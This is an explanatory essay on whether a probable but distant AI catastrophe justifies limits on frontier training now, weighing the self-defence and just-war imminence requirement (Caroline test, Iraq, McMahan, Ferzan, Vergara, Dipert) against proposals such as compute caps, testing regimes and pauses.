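# Can a high probability of distant catastrophe justify restricting AI development now, or must the danger be imminent?

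## What is the dispute about?

Many AI researchers, and some people who run AI companies, think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Some of them want governments to limit the training of the most capable systems now, although the catastrophe they fear may be years away. Their opponents argue that a distant danger does not justify restrictions now. Most writers on the ethics of self-defence and war have held that a danger must be imminent before anyone may use force against it, and the dispute over AI is partly about whether that condition also applies to restrictions on AI development.

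Reduced to its steps, the case for limits runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
2. Limits on the training of the most capable systems would lower the probability of that catastrophe.
3. Limits are therefore justified now, whenever the catastrophe would come.

Neither premise contains a date, so the conclusion doesn't need one. But the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A curfew on all young men would reduce the number of assaults, but few people think this justifies one. Anyone who accepts the argument relies on a further principle, roughly that a government may restrict what people do when the restriction makes a grave harm sufficiently less likely without imposing too great a burden, however far off the harm is. The dispute about imminence concerns that last clause.

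The word "probably" also covers a wide range of probabilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a recent book's thesis that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. Their case does not depend on that thesis, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, derives a duty to regulate from a still lower threshold, a "non-trivial" chance. A 10% chance is not high in the ordinary sense, so an argument based on it depends on the size of the loss. Someone could consistently hold that a near-certain catastrophe justifies restrictions now even if it is distant, but deny that a 10% chance of one does.

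The reply that catastrophe is too distant also has weaker and stronger versions. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records one that was common before the present generation of models: superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away, so work on their dangers wastes effort. The survey answers that nobody can exclude an earlier arrival, and that concern need not depend on imminence. This seems right about research effort, because one person's worry places no burden on others. The reply has more force against a prohibition, which does burden others. Its defender can accept both of the survey's points and still deny that they justify a prohibition now. The defender can argue that a company training a model this year may harm nobody by doing so, that the feared harm would require years of further decisions by many people, and that those people remain entitled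 to go about their business until the harm is near.

This reply has a parallel in criminal law. In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) summarises the doctrine that a person may use otherwise criminal force if he reasonably believes it necessary against an unlawful and imminent attack. Allhoff asks what the imminence requirement adds when force is already necessary, and concludes that the law should drop it. Others defend the requirement because the defender may be wrong about the threat and the other party is still free to desist.

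### The terms

Imminence, as a condition for acting against a threatened harm, means that the harm is close in time. A pan of oil already smoking on the stove is an imminent fire danger, and most people would let a neighbour break down the kitchen door to deal with it. They would expect him to write a letter about a frayed wire behind the wall, which may start a fire some winter but is not an imminent danger.

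Pre-emptive action targets a harm believed to be about to happen. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara gives the example of an attacker with a knife, whom an innocent person may fight off before the first stab. In his example involving states, State A knows that State B will be ready to invade in a week, and strikes first. Preventive action targets a harm expected later, with no sign that it is about to happen. In Vergara's example, State B is arming and would gain military supremacy in several decades, so State A attacks it now. Prevention need not be violent, or even hostile. A family that takes the car keys from a grandfather with failing sight acts preventively, because nobody thinks he is about to crash.

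According to Vergara, writers on just war generally permit a strike a week before a threatened attack but forbid one decades before. He would instead distinguish pre-emption from prevention by how certain the attack is. The usual definition, based on time, is more useful for the AI dispute because it leaves open whether certainty can justify acting early, as imminence can. By that definition, a limit on training that takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous system is preventive.

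A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, whereas a frequency is how often something happens. A traveller who is 90% sure that she locked her front door has a credence of 0.9, which she did not get by counting past departures. An insurer who knows that one house in two hundred floods each year knows a frequency. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, was giving a credence when he spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability" of catastrophe (quoted in Scher et al.), since there is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

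A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone does, or does not, adopt a stated policy. A mechanic makes two of them when he tells a customer that she will probably skid this winter on her old tyres but probably not on new ones. To claim that limits would lower the probability of catastrophe is to compare two such forecasts. If *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without limits and *p*₁ is the probability with them, the benefit of the limits is *p*₀ − *p*₁. Limits that would lower the probability from 60% to 58% reduce it by two percentage points. Limits that would lower it from 10% to 2% reduce it by eight, although the danger was much smaller to begin with. So a high probability of catastrophe does not favour limits by itself, because the limits might do nothing to lower it.

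In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. He therefore rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He takes this as a reason to build carefully, but a supporter of a complete halt could accept the same premise and see it as a reason to stop.

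### Three dates

People who argue about whether it is too early to act often confuse three dates: the date of the harm, the date when conclusive evidence appears, and the last effective moment, after which action can no longer avert the harm. Suppose that engineers inspect an old dam in 2026, find that seeping water is washing clay out of its core, and expect the dam to fail around 2040. Conclusive evidence would be muddy water bursting from the foot of the wall, which in this dam would appear about a day before the collapse. The repair takes six years, because the operators must drain the reservoir and rebuild the core, so the last effective moment is 2034. A council that waits for conclusive evidence, or for the collapse to become imminent, will be about six years too late to begin the repair.

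Each remedy has its own last effective moment. Evacuating the valley might take three hours, so muddy water would be warning enough. Someone who says in 2030 that it is too early to act may be right about the evacuation but badly wrong about the repair. Sometimes, though, the evidence can arrive in time for the repair. If new sensors could establish by 2029 whether the core was eroding, the council could wait for the readings and still have five years to spare.

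Supporters of early limits believe that the last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe will come before the danger is imminent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if we wait until the last second to address the risks, we will be too late. According to Scher and colleagues, states will keep to a limit on training only if they can check on one another, and they can do so because advanced AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by a concentrated supply chain. The longer states take to reach an agreement, the more likely it is that chips spread, that the supply chain becomes less concentrated, or that AI systems begin to speed up AI research. An agreement could therefore become unworkable well before any system could do great harm. This is an empirical claim and could turn out false. If chips stayed easy to trace, the last chance to act effectively would come later.

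Nobody knows when that moment is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. Amodei wants to slow the car, and Häggström says the driver must stop it. The comparison fairly represents our ignorance of the date, but it assumes that the car is near the canyon, which is much of what a sceptic disputes.

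### What the limits would be

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. During the run, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Using the finished model to answer questions is a separate process called inference.

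Frontier training needs so many chips that a regulator can in principle find it and measure it. This makes it possible to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and would train under monitoring. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. The prohibition would cover training runs of a size developers had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that existed when they wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

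Computation is an imperfect measure of ability. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that publishes on AI risk, likens a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers design a more efficient engine. Scher and colleagues accept this problem, so they would also restrict some research on algorithms.

The proposals differ greatly in severity, and reporting duties are among the mildest. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026, which would require frontier companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to report serious incidents. Under such duties, companies would inform the government that a training run was under way but would not have to stop it.

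Prior approval goes further. Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the November outline, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would base these decisions on a model's capabilities rather than on computation, though Diario TI notes that he gives no specific values. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

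Other rules would limit the pace of development. Amodei suggests that a company that trains a much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary period of 14 days and has delayed pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Governments could also set a cap on computation that rises slowly each year.

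A temporary pause would stop all frontier training. In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No pause followed. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a much longer pause that more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips suited only to inference, and frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years.

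The most demanding proposal is an international cap. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a pair of thresholds that the United States and China would lead other states in enforcing. They want the cap to be international because, if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Anthropic raised the same difficulty in June 2026, when it said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped alone. The headline of the Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) is stronger than the company's statement that the world should have the option.

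Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A society could build this ability now without using it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, takes roughly this approach. It calls for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not demand that anyone slow down yet. An objection to restricting people before a danger is imminent applies much less to such preparations.

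Even people who want actual restrictions disagree widely. Amodei calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. The two governments that matter most have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reports.

Under most of these proposals, people could keep using the AI products they already have. 80,000 Hours says this of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Scher and colleagues include continued access to current systems in their agreement, and inference-only chips would be made to run existing models. The losses would fall on developers, investors and anyone who would have benefited from the models that were never trained. That last group may be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father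 died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

Three questions decide how much the distance of the danger matters. Can a high probability of harm replace the imminence that law and ethics have required? Are forecasts that reach years ahead, about a technology without precedent, reliable enough to justify a restriction now? And does a requirement developed for killing and war apply at all to a rule about how much computation a company may use? If the imminence requirement does not apply to training runs, supporters of limits need not show that probability can replace imminence, but they still need forecasts good enough to justify the limits.

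## Why do law and ethics ask that a danger be imminent?

In 1837 rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers brought them men and supplies on a steamboat called the Caroline. On 29 December Canadian militiamen crossed the border, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American died in the raid, which Britain called self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

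Webster's words, known as the Caroline test, became the standard for judging a strike made before an attack, and the Nuremberg tribunal applied them after the Second World War to Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark. The test is so strict that the raid on the Caroline may have failed it. According to *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the affair, people at the time disagreed about the raid, often along national lines, and a historian later concluded that it "hardly met" Webster's requirements. The test requires both "no moment for deliberation" and "no choice of means," but a person can run out of alternatives long before an attack, while there is still time to deliberate.

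The United Nations Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Defending Imminence*, the legal scholar Ferzan describes two ways lawyers have read this clause. Some hold that a state must now wait for the attack itself. Others hold that the Charter left the Caroline test in force, so a state may still strike first against an imminent attack. Neither group allows a state to strike at a distant threat.

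### The 2002 Strategy and Iraq

On 20 September 2002 President George W. Bush sent Congress a new National Security Strategy, which PBS (2002) reported would support his campaign for possible military action against Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein. In the fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the White House observed that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argued that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" because terrorists and hostile states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. It said that the case for acting grew stronger as the threat grew greater, even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain.

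This argument is partly sound, because if an attack comes without warning, a state that waits for visible signs of it will be too late. But the administration relied mainly on the size of the possible loss, and it did not say how probable an attack had to be before the United States could act.

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and gave self-defence as one of its legal grounds, although Iraq had not attacked it and was not about to. *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (Clough and Stiltner, 2007) quotes Bush's 2003 reply to people who wanted to wait for an imminent threat: "Since when have terrorists and tyrants announced their intentions". No stockpiles of banned weapons turned up, and David Kay, the former chief weapons inspector in Iraq, said in January 2004 that "we were all wrong".

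Ferzan objects that the United States rejected the imminence requirement while claiming to adapt it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan agrees in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, where he argues that the administration claimed a right to preventive defence under the less controversial name of pre-emption. They seem to be right, because a danger that may arrive at any time in the next twenty years can be grave, and even probable, without being imminent in any ordinary sense. Whether the administration was wrong to drop the requirement depends on what the requirement is for.

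Imminence could matter for at least six reasons. It is evidence that the harm will come. Waiting for it gives an attacker time to change his mind. It shows that no milder means remain, and that the police and courts can no longer help. It is hard to fake, so requiring it limits abuse. And it may show that the attacker has done something that leaves him no grounds to complain about being stopped. A high probability of harm can serve some of these purposes but not all of them.

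### Evidence and changes of mind

Someone who sees a man raise a knife has better reason to expect harm than someone who has heard that the man holds a grudge. If imminence matters only as evidence that harm is coming, preventive war is wrong because the evidence for a distant attack is usually too weak.

McMahan denies that this reason can draw a sharp line between imminent and distant attacks. Even an attack in progress may do no harm, because the attacker may be incompetent, repent, or collapse. A distant attack can be more likely to cause harm than one in progress. In his Paralysis Case, you have an illness that will begin to paralyse you completely but temporarily in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you cannot move. You overhear him explain the plan to a confederate, and in his house you find a diary that sets out the details and says that the prospect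 of punishment will not deter him. You go to the police without the diary, and your enemy, a former psychiatrist, persuades them that you are deluded. You cannot flee, because only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks that you may kill him now if nothing else would save you.

So high probability can replace imminence as evidence, provided the probability is well founded. The Paralysis Case does not show how often that condition will be met, because its attack is at most weeks away and the one man who will decide whether to carry it out has announced it and written it down. McMahan doubts that anyone can predict the conduct of states nearly as well, because it depends on many officials with conflicting aims. He suggests counting how many predictions in last year's newspapers came true.

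The possibility that an attacker will change his mind is partly a matter of evidence too. Joshua Dressler, a legal scholar whom Ferzan quotes, calls human beings the "wild cards" in any prediction, and thinks the risk of error grows dangerously when the predicted event is far in the future. A sound estimate already allows for a change of mind. If a man is 95% likely to carry out his plan, the remaining 5% includes the chance that he relents.

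The law may also wait out of respect for a potential attacker, who is entitled to decide for himself until he acts. He is still free to decide even when others can predict his decision, so a forecast doesn't remove this reason to wait. But waiting puts somebody else at risk. Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, imagines a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him at the end of the week. If the captive must give the kidnapper every chance to relent, he risks being killed a day early. Robinson thinks the captive may act sooner, and Ferzan agrees about this case, though chiefly because the kidnapping is already a grave wrong. It is much less clear that anyone may interrupt the deliberations of a person who has done nothing yet.

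### Alternatives and outside help

When a threat is years away, there are usually other options to try first. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee argues that preventive war can hardly be a last resort, because a state that expects aggression at some indefinite time can still negotiate, form alliances or strengthen its deterrent. These options remain even when an attack is very likely. If a neighbour will almost certainly attack in ten years unless something changes, the state can use those years to try to prevent the attack by other means.

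Lee's argument is weaker when the only option that would work will be gone before an attack is imminent. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, when Israel had no reason to expect a particular attack at a particular time. According to McMahan, Israel reasonably believed this was its only realistic chance, because the reactor would soon be active and bombing it then would have released radioactive material on a catastrophic scale.

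For this reason, some criminal lawyers would replace the imminence requirement with a rule that force must be "immediately necessary". They would ask when the defender has to act, rather than when the attacker will. Ferzan objects that such a rule would let a defender make up for weak evidence by pointing to his shrinking chances of saving himself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will try to kill B, and B has a 70% chance of saving himself if he acts today. Later the chance of an attack will be 70%, but B's chance of success will have fallen to 30%. If B may act as early as an effective defence requires, he may kill A today, even though on today's evidence A will probably never attack him.

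A defender therefore has to examine the milder means themselves to show that none remain. Many of them take too long to work when the danger is near, but a high probability of harm doesn't rule out any of them.

Help from the police is one of those means, and the law expects people to rely on it. George Fletcher, another criminal law scholar, gave an example on FindLaw in 2002. If a loan shark threatens to kill a man in two weeks and the man kills him first, the man will lose in court. He may win if the loan shark is at his house, pointing a gun and telling him to say his prayers. In the first case, he has two weeks to go to the police. If the loan shark were more likely to mean it, the man would only have more reason to go, and the police would be more likely to believe him.

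Public authorities can also fail for reasons other than lack of time. The police in the Paralysis Case believe the wrong man. Ferzan reports that police have advised some battered women not to file complaints, to avoid provoking their husbands. She considers the UN Security Council, the nearest equivalent of the police between states, more political and less legitimate than a local force. In these cases the defender's reason to act alone is that nobody will help, which may be true whether the danger is near or distant. This concern hardly applies to an ordinary law that restricts a company, because there the public authority is itself acting.

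### Judging one's own case

A state that decides whether its neighbour is dangerous enough to attack has an interest in the answer. Clough and Stiltner trace this worry to Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, who wrote in 1625 that the danger must be "immediate and imminent in point of time" and that people deceive themselves and others if they accept any sort of fear as a reason to kill first. Grotius cited Cicero, who observed that most wrongs begin in fear and asked who could safely give a man the right to kill anyone he says he fears may later kill him.

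The arguments for the Iraq war show how a rule permitting preventive war can be misapplied. The Bush administration claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. The claim about the weapons was false. Critics observed that all three claims could be made about the United States from Iraq's side, yet nobody in the administration would have granted Iraq a right to attack first. McMahan adds that citizens of most countries believe that any threats they face are unjust and any threats they pose are just, so they would misapply even a correct rule about preventive war. Lee expects the damage to spread, because each preventive war makes the next one easier to excuse and states that fear a surprise attack have a reason to attack first.

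An imminent attack is harder to invent than a distant one, because other governments can check whether an army is gathering at a border but have no such way to check a claimed 90% probability. But the requirement protects people only if "imminent" keeps its ordinary meaning. Clough and Stiltner quote George Weigel, a Catholic writer, who argued that the nature of certain regimes makes their mere possession of weapons of mass destruction an "imminent danger". Anyone who uses the word that way can meet the requirement without any sign that an attack is coming.

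A rule based on high probability would be even easier to abuse, because the state that wanted to attack would also supply the estimate, and it could report 95% as easily as 60%. Lee considers requiring states to get permission from an international body first, but doubts that this would be enough, because the body's judgements would remain controversial and open to bias. If such a body did prevent abuse, it would do so because it was independent, not because the required probability was high.

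### What the target has done

Even if an impartial observer could say exactly how probable a harm was, a person who had done nothing wrong would still have grounds to object to being harmed to prevent it. In ethics, a person is liable to be restrained or harmed in defence of others when he has done something that removes those grounds.

Ferzan shows why need alone does not justify self-defence. B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, a jealous man who always carries a gun and is quick to draw it. B reasonably believes that A will eventually find out and kill him, and that he will be unable to defend himself then. If only need and probability mattered, B would be allowed to shoot A now, even though A has no wish to hurt him. Ferzan concludes that self-defence is a response to aggression, and that imminence matters because it marks the conduct that counts as aggression.

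McMahan tests the same idea with a much higher probability. In his Future Killer Case, people with a rare combination of genes have a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, even after the best treatment. Doctors find this combination in a five-year-old boy who torments animals and bullies other children but has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep him away from others for life if nothing gentler would work. McMahan accepts that this may be permissible but thinks it would still wrong the boy, who has done nothing to make himself liable to confinement. Society would be overriding his complaint because the need was so great, as it does when it quarantines someone with a dangerous disease.

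Because of this distinction, people who lock up the boy owe him compensation that they would not owe a convicted murderer, and they may have to go to considerable lengths to give him a normal and happy life. It would also be wrong to kill him merely to make his potential victims a little safer. So a probability above 99% can help justify restraining someone, but it cannot make the restraint just to that person. A limit on AI training would presumably take less to justify than lifelong confinement, because it is a lighter burden and would neither kill nor imprison developers.

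McMahan describes three kinds of case in which preventive defence may be just to its target, so he does not conclude that only people who pose an imminent threat are liable.

In some cases, the target is already committing a different wrong that makes the later attack more likely. For example, a man with a history of violent, jealous rages is holding his wife captive. In two days he will leave for a year's military service, and he is drunk, menacing and convinced that she will be unfaithful while he is away. He has not yet attacked her, but she reasonably fears for her life. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but McMahan thinks the captivity and the threat to her life together do, so she may kill him in his sleep. The captivity makes him liable because it wrongs her and also exposes her to the later attack. If he were only cheating on his taxes, he would not be liable.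 McMahan thinks Iraq might have become liable to preventive action in a similar way if it had possessed banned weapons in 2003, in breach of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War.

Other targets have begun to prepare. The enemy in the Paralysis Case has planned the murder in his diary, and criminal law already punishes some preparation as conspiracy. McMahan counts Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a strike on a target of this kind. An official Baghdad newspaper had written that Iraq intended to use the reactor against "the Zionist enemy", and Iraq had remained officially at war with Israel since 1949. Fletcher wrote on FindLaw that the reactor fell well short of an imminent attack. If McMahan is right that the raid was still legitimate, a state can become liable to defensive force before it poses an imminent threat.

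The most controversial cases involve only an intention. McMahan changes the Paralysis Case so that the enemy has made no plans, but has decided to kill you and tells you so. McMahan thinks the decision alone makes the enemy liable, because he is responsible for greatly increasing the risk to you. Ferzan requires some aggressive action, because a new intention is hard to tell apart from a passing wish and the person who has it still controls whether to act on it. McMahan admits that without an "intentionometer" to read other people's minds, the evidence will almost never be good enough.

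Ferzan's own examples suggest that the action need not be close in time to the harm. In one, two hikers are crossing a desert and running out of water. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other, who now has a sprained ankle. As the attacker walks past, he holds up a box of rat poison and vows to poison the next water hole after filling his canteen. Ferzan allows the injured hiker to use force at once and concedes that the imminence requirement is sometimes too strict. Her disagreement with McMahan is therefore mostly about what a person must have done to become liable. Both hold that a prediction, however reliable, cannot make someone liable if he has done nothing, in deed or in thought.

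Liability is harder to establish in war, because most of the people a preventive war kills did not plan the aggression. Soldiers who have not yet mobilised may know nothing of the plan, and some will have left the army before the attack. McMahan allows that volunteers may share some responsibility once their government starts to plan an unjust war, since they chose to enlist, but conscripts share very little. He concludes that a preventive war could be just in principle, but that a state could very rarely justify one in practice. Better intelligence about the plans would not remove this obstacle, because a conscript who knows nothing of them is no more responsible when the attack is 99% likely than when it is 50% likely.

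## Can near-certainty take the place of closeness in time?

Vergara thinks it can. He argues that a state may strike first when an unjust attack is nearly certain, and that its date matters only because near attacks are usually more certain than distant ones. If he is right, a catastrophe that is probable enough could justify action long before it is close.

Vergara imagines two cases involving two states, Echoa and Echor. In the first, Echoa has intelligence that there is a 5% chance Echor will attack in three days. In the second, the intelligence is that there is a 95% chance Echor will attack in ten years. In both cases, Echoa can repel the attack only by striking at once. According to Vergara, the usual test permits the strike in the first case, because the threat is imminent, and forbids it in the second. He thinks this is the wrong way round, because the first strike would probably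 hit a country that was not going to attack, whereas the second would prevent an attack that was almost certain.

The first case is a weaker objection to the usual test than Vergara supposes. Someone who requires imminence can treat it as one necessary condition among several, and a government that is 95% confident of peace this week does not believe that an attack is imminent. *Just Strike* (Huntsman 2018), a thesis written as a guide for military commanders, treats imminence this way. A commander must justifiably believe both that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack and that her decision cannot wait. Echoa's commander could meet the second requirement but not the first.

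The second case is harder to answer, because anyone who insists on imminence must tell Echoa to wait until it can no longer defend itself, even though Echoa is nearly sure that the attack will come.

### Parfit on nearness

Vergara explains the attachment to imminence with the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of a "bias towards the near". People care less about the further future, so they bring pleasures forward and postpone pains. A man with a bad tooth may put off the dentist until next month although he knows the treatment will hurt just as much then. Parfit held that we should discount a future event for its uncertainty but not for mere distance in time. Vergara thinks states have the same bias, and that writers on war have built it into their theories. He says imminence is a useful proxy for certainty, but it is irrational to give it any weight of its own.

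Parfit seems right that if an attack would kill a thousand people, their deaths are no less bad because they are ten years away. But the imminence requirement need not rest on caring less about later deaths. Echoa's government could care as much about an attack in ten years as about one on Friday, and still think that it must not kill people in Echor while it has other ways to protect itself, or before anyone there has done anything wrong. Even if the bias towards the near explains why people neglect distant threats, it does not undermine these reasons for restraint.

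A proxy can also be worth keeping in a rule even if it does not matter in itself. Speed is a proxy for dangerous driving, and some drivers are safe at 140 km/h, but a law that let each driver judge his own safety would work badly. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, pre-emption and prevention do not differ morally in principle, which is also Vergara's view. But pre-emptive war is more legitimate in practice, according to the essay, because the evidence that an adversary will attack is usually better when the attack is near.

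Even that evidence is often poor. The same essay points out that rivals can rarely be sure whether the other side is mobilising to attack or to defend itself. It cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. If governments are seldom sure what an army already on the move will do, they will hardly ever have good reason to be 95% sure of an attack ten years away.

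Vergara concludes that preventive war is unjustified because no certain threats could justify it. This follows largely from his redefinition of preventive war as war against an uncertain threat, so it does little to show that real distant threats are never certain enough. His example is a state that invades its neighbour because of a 10% chance that the neighbour will one day invade it. He objects that the neighbour has not yet violated anyone's rights, and that we have a duty not to endanger others, which drunk drivers breach even when nobody gets hurt. He concedes only that it may be difficult or impossible to determine how certain a distant threat is. That is still a large concession, because a government that cannot establish the 95% should not act on it.

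### Changing the cases

In both of Vergara's cases, the strike works only if it comes at once. Suppose instead that in the second case a defence in year nine would work just as well. The probability of attack is still 95%, but Echoa now has much less reason to strike today. Imagine a hundred pairs of states in this position. If every Echoa strikes today, there will be a hundred wars. If every Echoa waits until year nine, when it can see whether an attack is coming, there will be at most ninety-five, and fewer if some pairs settle their quarrels before then. Waiting makes no Echoa less safe, because we are assuming that the later defence is equally effective.

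A high probability is therefore a reason to prevent the harm, but it does not determine when to act. In Vergara's original case, Echoa must act now because today is the last moment when acting would be effective. Huntsman defines imminence partly as the last window of opportunity for a decision. On that definition, a deadline can be imminent when the harm is not. But Huntsman also requires an aggressor who is poised to attack, so on his view the deadline alone would not justify a strike.

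The first case changes just as much if the attack would be worse. Suppose that Echoa has ten million people, that an ordinary attack would kill 20,000 of them, and that Echoa's strike would kill 5,000 people in Echor. A 5% chance of the attack amounts to 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), a fifth of the number the strike would cause. Now suppose that the attack would kill everyone in Echoa. The expected deaths rise to 500,000, a hundred times the number the strike would cause. Many people who would condemn a strike to prevent the ordinary attack would accept one to prevent the greater attack, although the probability is 5% in both cases, because a lower probability seems sufficient when the possible loss is greater.

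If expected deaths were all that mattered, though, Echoa could strike at any chance of annihilation above one in two thousand. American policy after the September 2001 attacks came close to this reasoning. Huntsman recalls that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistanis were helping al-Qaeda build a weapon of mass destruction, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to respond as if it were certain. A 1% chance of a terrible loss may well justify an urgent investigation. But treating it as a certainty ignores the 99% chance that the people attacked were not helping anyone build such a weapon.

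Blum and Luban (2014) argue in *Unsatisfying Wars* that a state that uses force to make itself safer usually transfers risk to other people, many of them innocent. They conclude that no state may demand zero risk for itself. As a check, they suggest that people who insist on far stricter protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or environmental hazards are probably overrating the foreign danger. This check would not rule out a strike against a 5% chance of annihilation within three days, because no country tolerates anything like that from disease. It would count against a state that struck over a risk of one in two thousand but tolerated comparable dangers at home.

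So 5% seems sufficient when the alternative is annihilation and nothing milder would work. But the strike would still probably kill 5,000 people whose country was not going to attack. As in McMahan's case of the boy with dangerous genes, the need may be great enough to override their complaint, but they would still have one.

To isolate the effect of time, we can change only the date of the attack and keep the 95% probability, the size of the loss and the need to strike today. If Parfit is right, the difference between an attack in three days and one in ten years does not matter in itself. But in the ten-year version, a soldier who would take part at eighteen is now eight years old. The official who would give the order may not yet hold office or want to attack anyone. The forecast could be accurate even though nobody in Echor has decided to attack. Distance in time then matters because of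 what people have not yet done, and a higher probability would not change that.

### What a government would have to know

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) argues that disputes about preventive war are mostly about knowledge. He would permit such a war if the threat to the nation's existence is substantial, an attack will eventually come, that attack will be unjustified, and waiting until after the enemy's first strike would seriously increase the risk to the nation or its forces. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing that each condition is met, and he assumes that it has exhausted every reasonable alternative to force.

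In Dipert's main example, a neighbour has attacked you and your family before and has sworn to do it again. A delivery man tells you that the neighbour has received a weapon, such as a mortar, against which you have no defence. The police will not help. You do not know whether the attack will come tomorrow, next week or next month, and you cannot disable the weapon without probably killing him. Dipert thinks that you may attack first. Most readers will probably agree, but the neighbour's past attacks and his oath make him liable as well as being evidence of what he will do. We therefore can't tell from this example whether a forecast alone could justify the same attack on a neighbour with a clean record.

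Writers who accept some first strikes often add that the danger must be urgent, so that there is a reason to act now rather than later. Dipert denies that urgency is a separate requirement. In his view, people know little about the future, but they gather information and correct their mistakes as time passes. The earlier a government acts, the more likely it is to act on an error that it would have found by waiting. So the better its evidence, the weaker the reason it needs for not waiting, and an infallible being such as God would not need one.

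This accounts for most of the value of waiting, but probably not all of it. Suppose Echoa knew for certain that Echor would attack in year ten, and could prevent the attack equally well by striking now or in year nine. Echoa would have nothing left to learn, but it would still have a reason to wait, because striking now would deprive the people of both countries of nine years of peace.

Dipert's account explains why the two variations on Vergara's cases come out as they do. He says that, very roughly, the justification for a first strike rises with the probability of the attack, the amount of harm and the danger in waiting. The year-nine variation removes the danger in waiting, and the annihilation variation increases the harm. But Dipert also requires each of the three factors to reach a minimum, rather than simply multiplying deaths by probabilities. The evidence must be overwhelming and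 the conclusion "all but certain". A nation that faces total destruction needs only slightly less certainty than one that might lose a single city, and evidence that makes a threat "somewhat likely" is never enough. Dipert would therefore forbid Echoa's strike at 5%, even to prevent annihilation. The 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable would also fall far short of his threshold, although he set it for wars and they are proposing limits on training.

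It is hard to decide between Dipert's rule and the arithmetic of expected deaths. His rule would require Echoa to accept a 5% chance that all its people will be dead by the weekend, which few governments would do. But under the arithmetic, a large enough imagined loss could justify almost anything. Dipert's strict minimum is easier to defend as a rule for governments, which may exaggerate the danger, than as a verdict on a case in which everyone knows the probability is exactly 5%.

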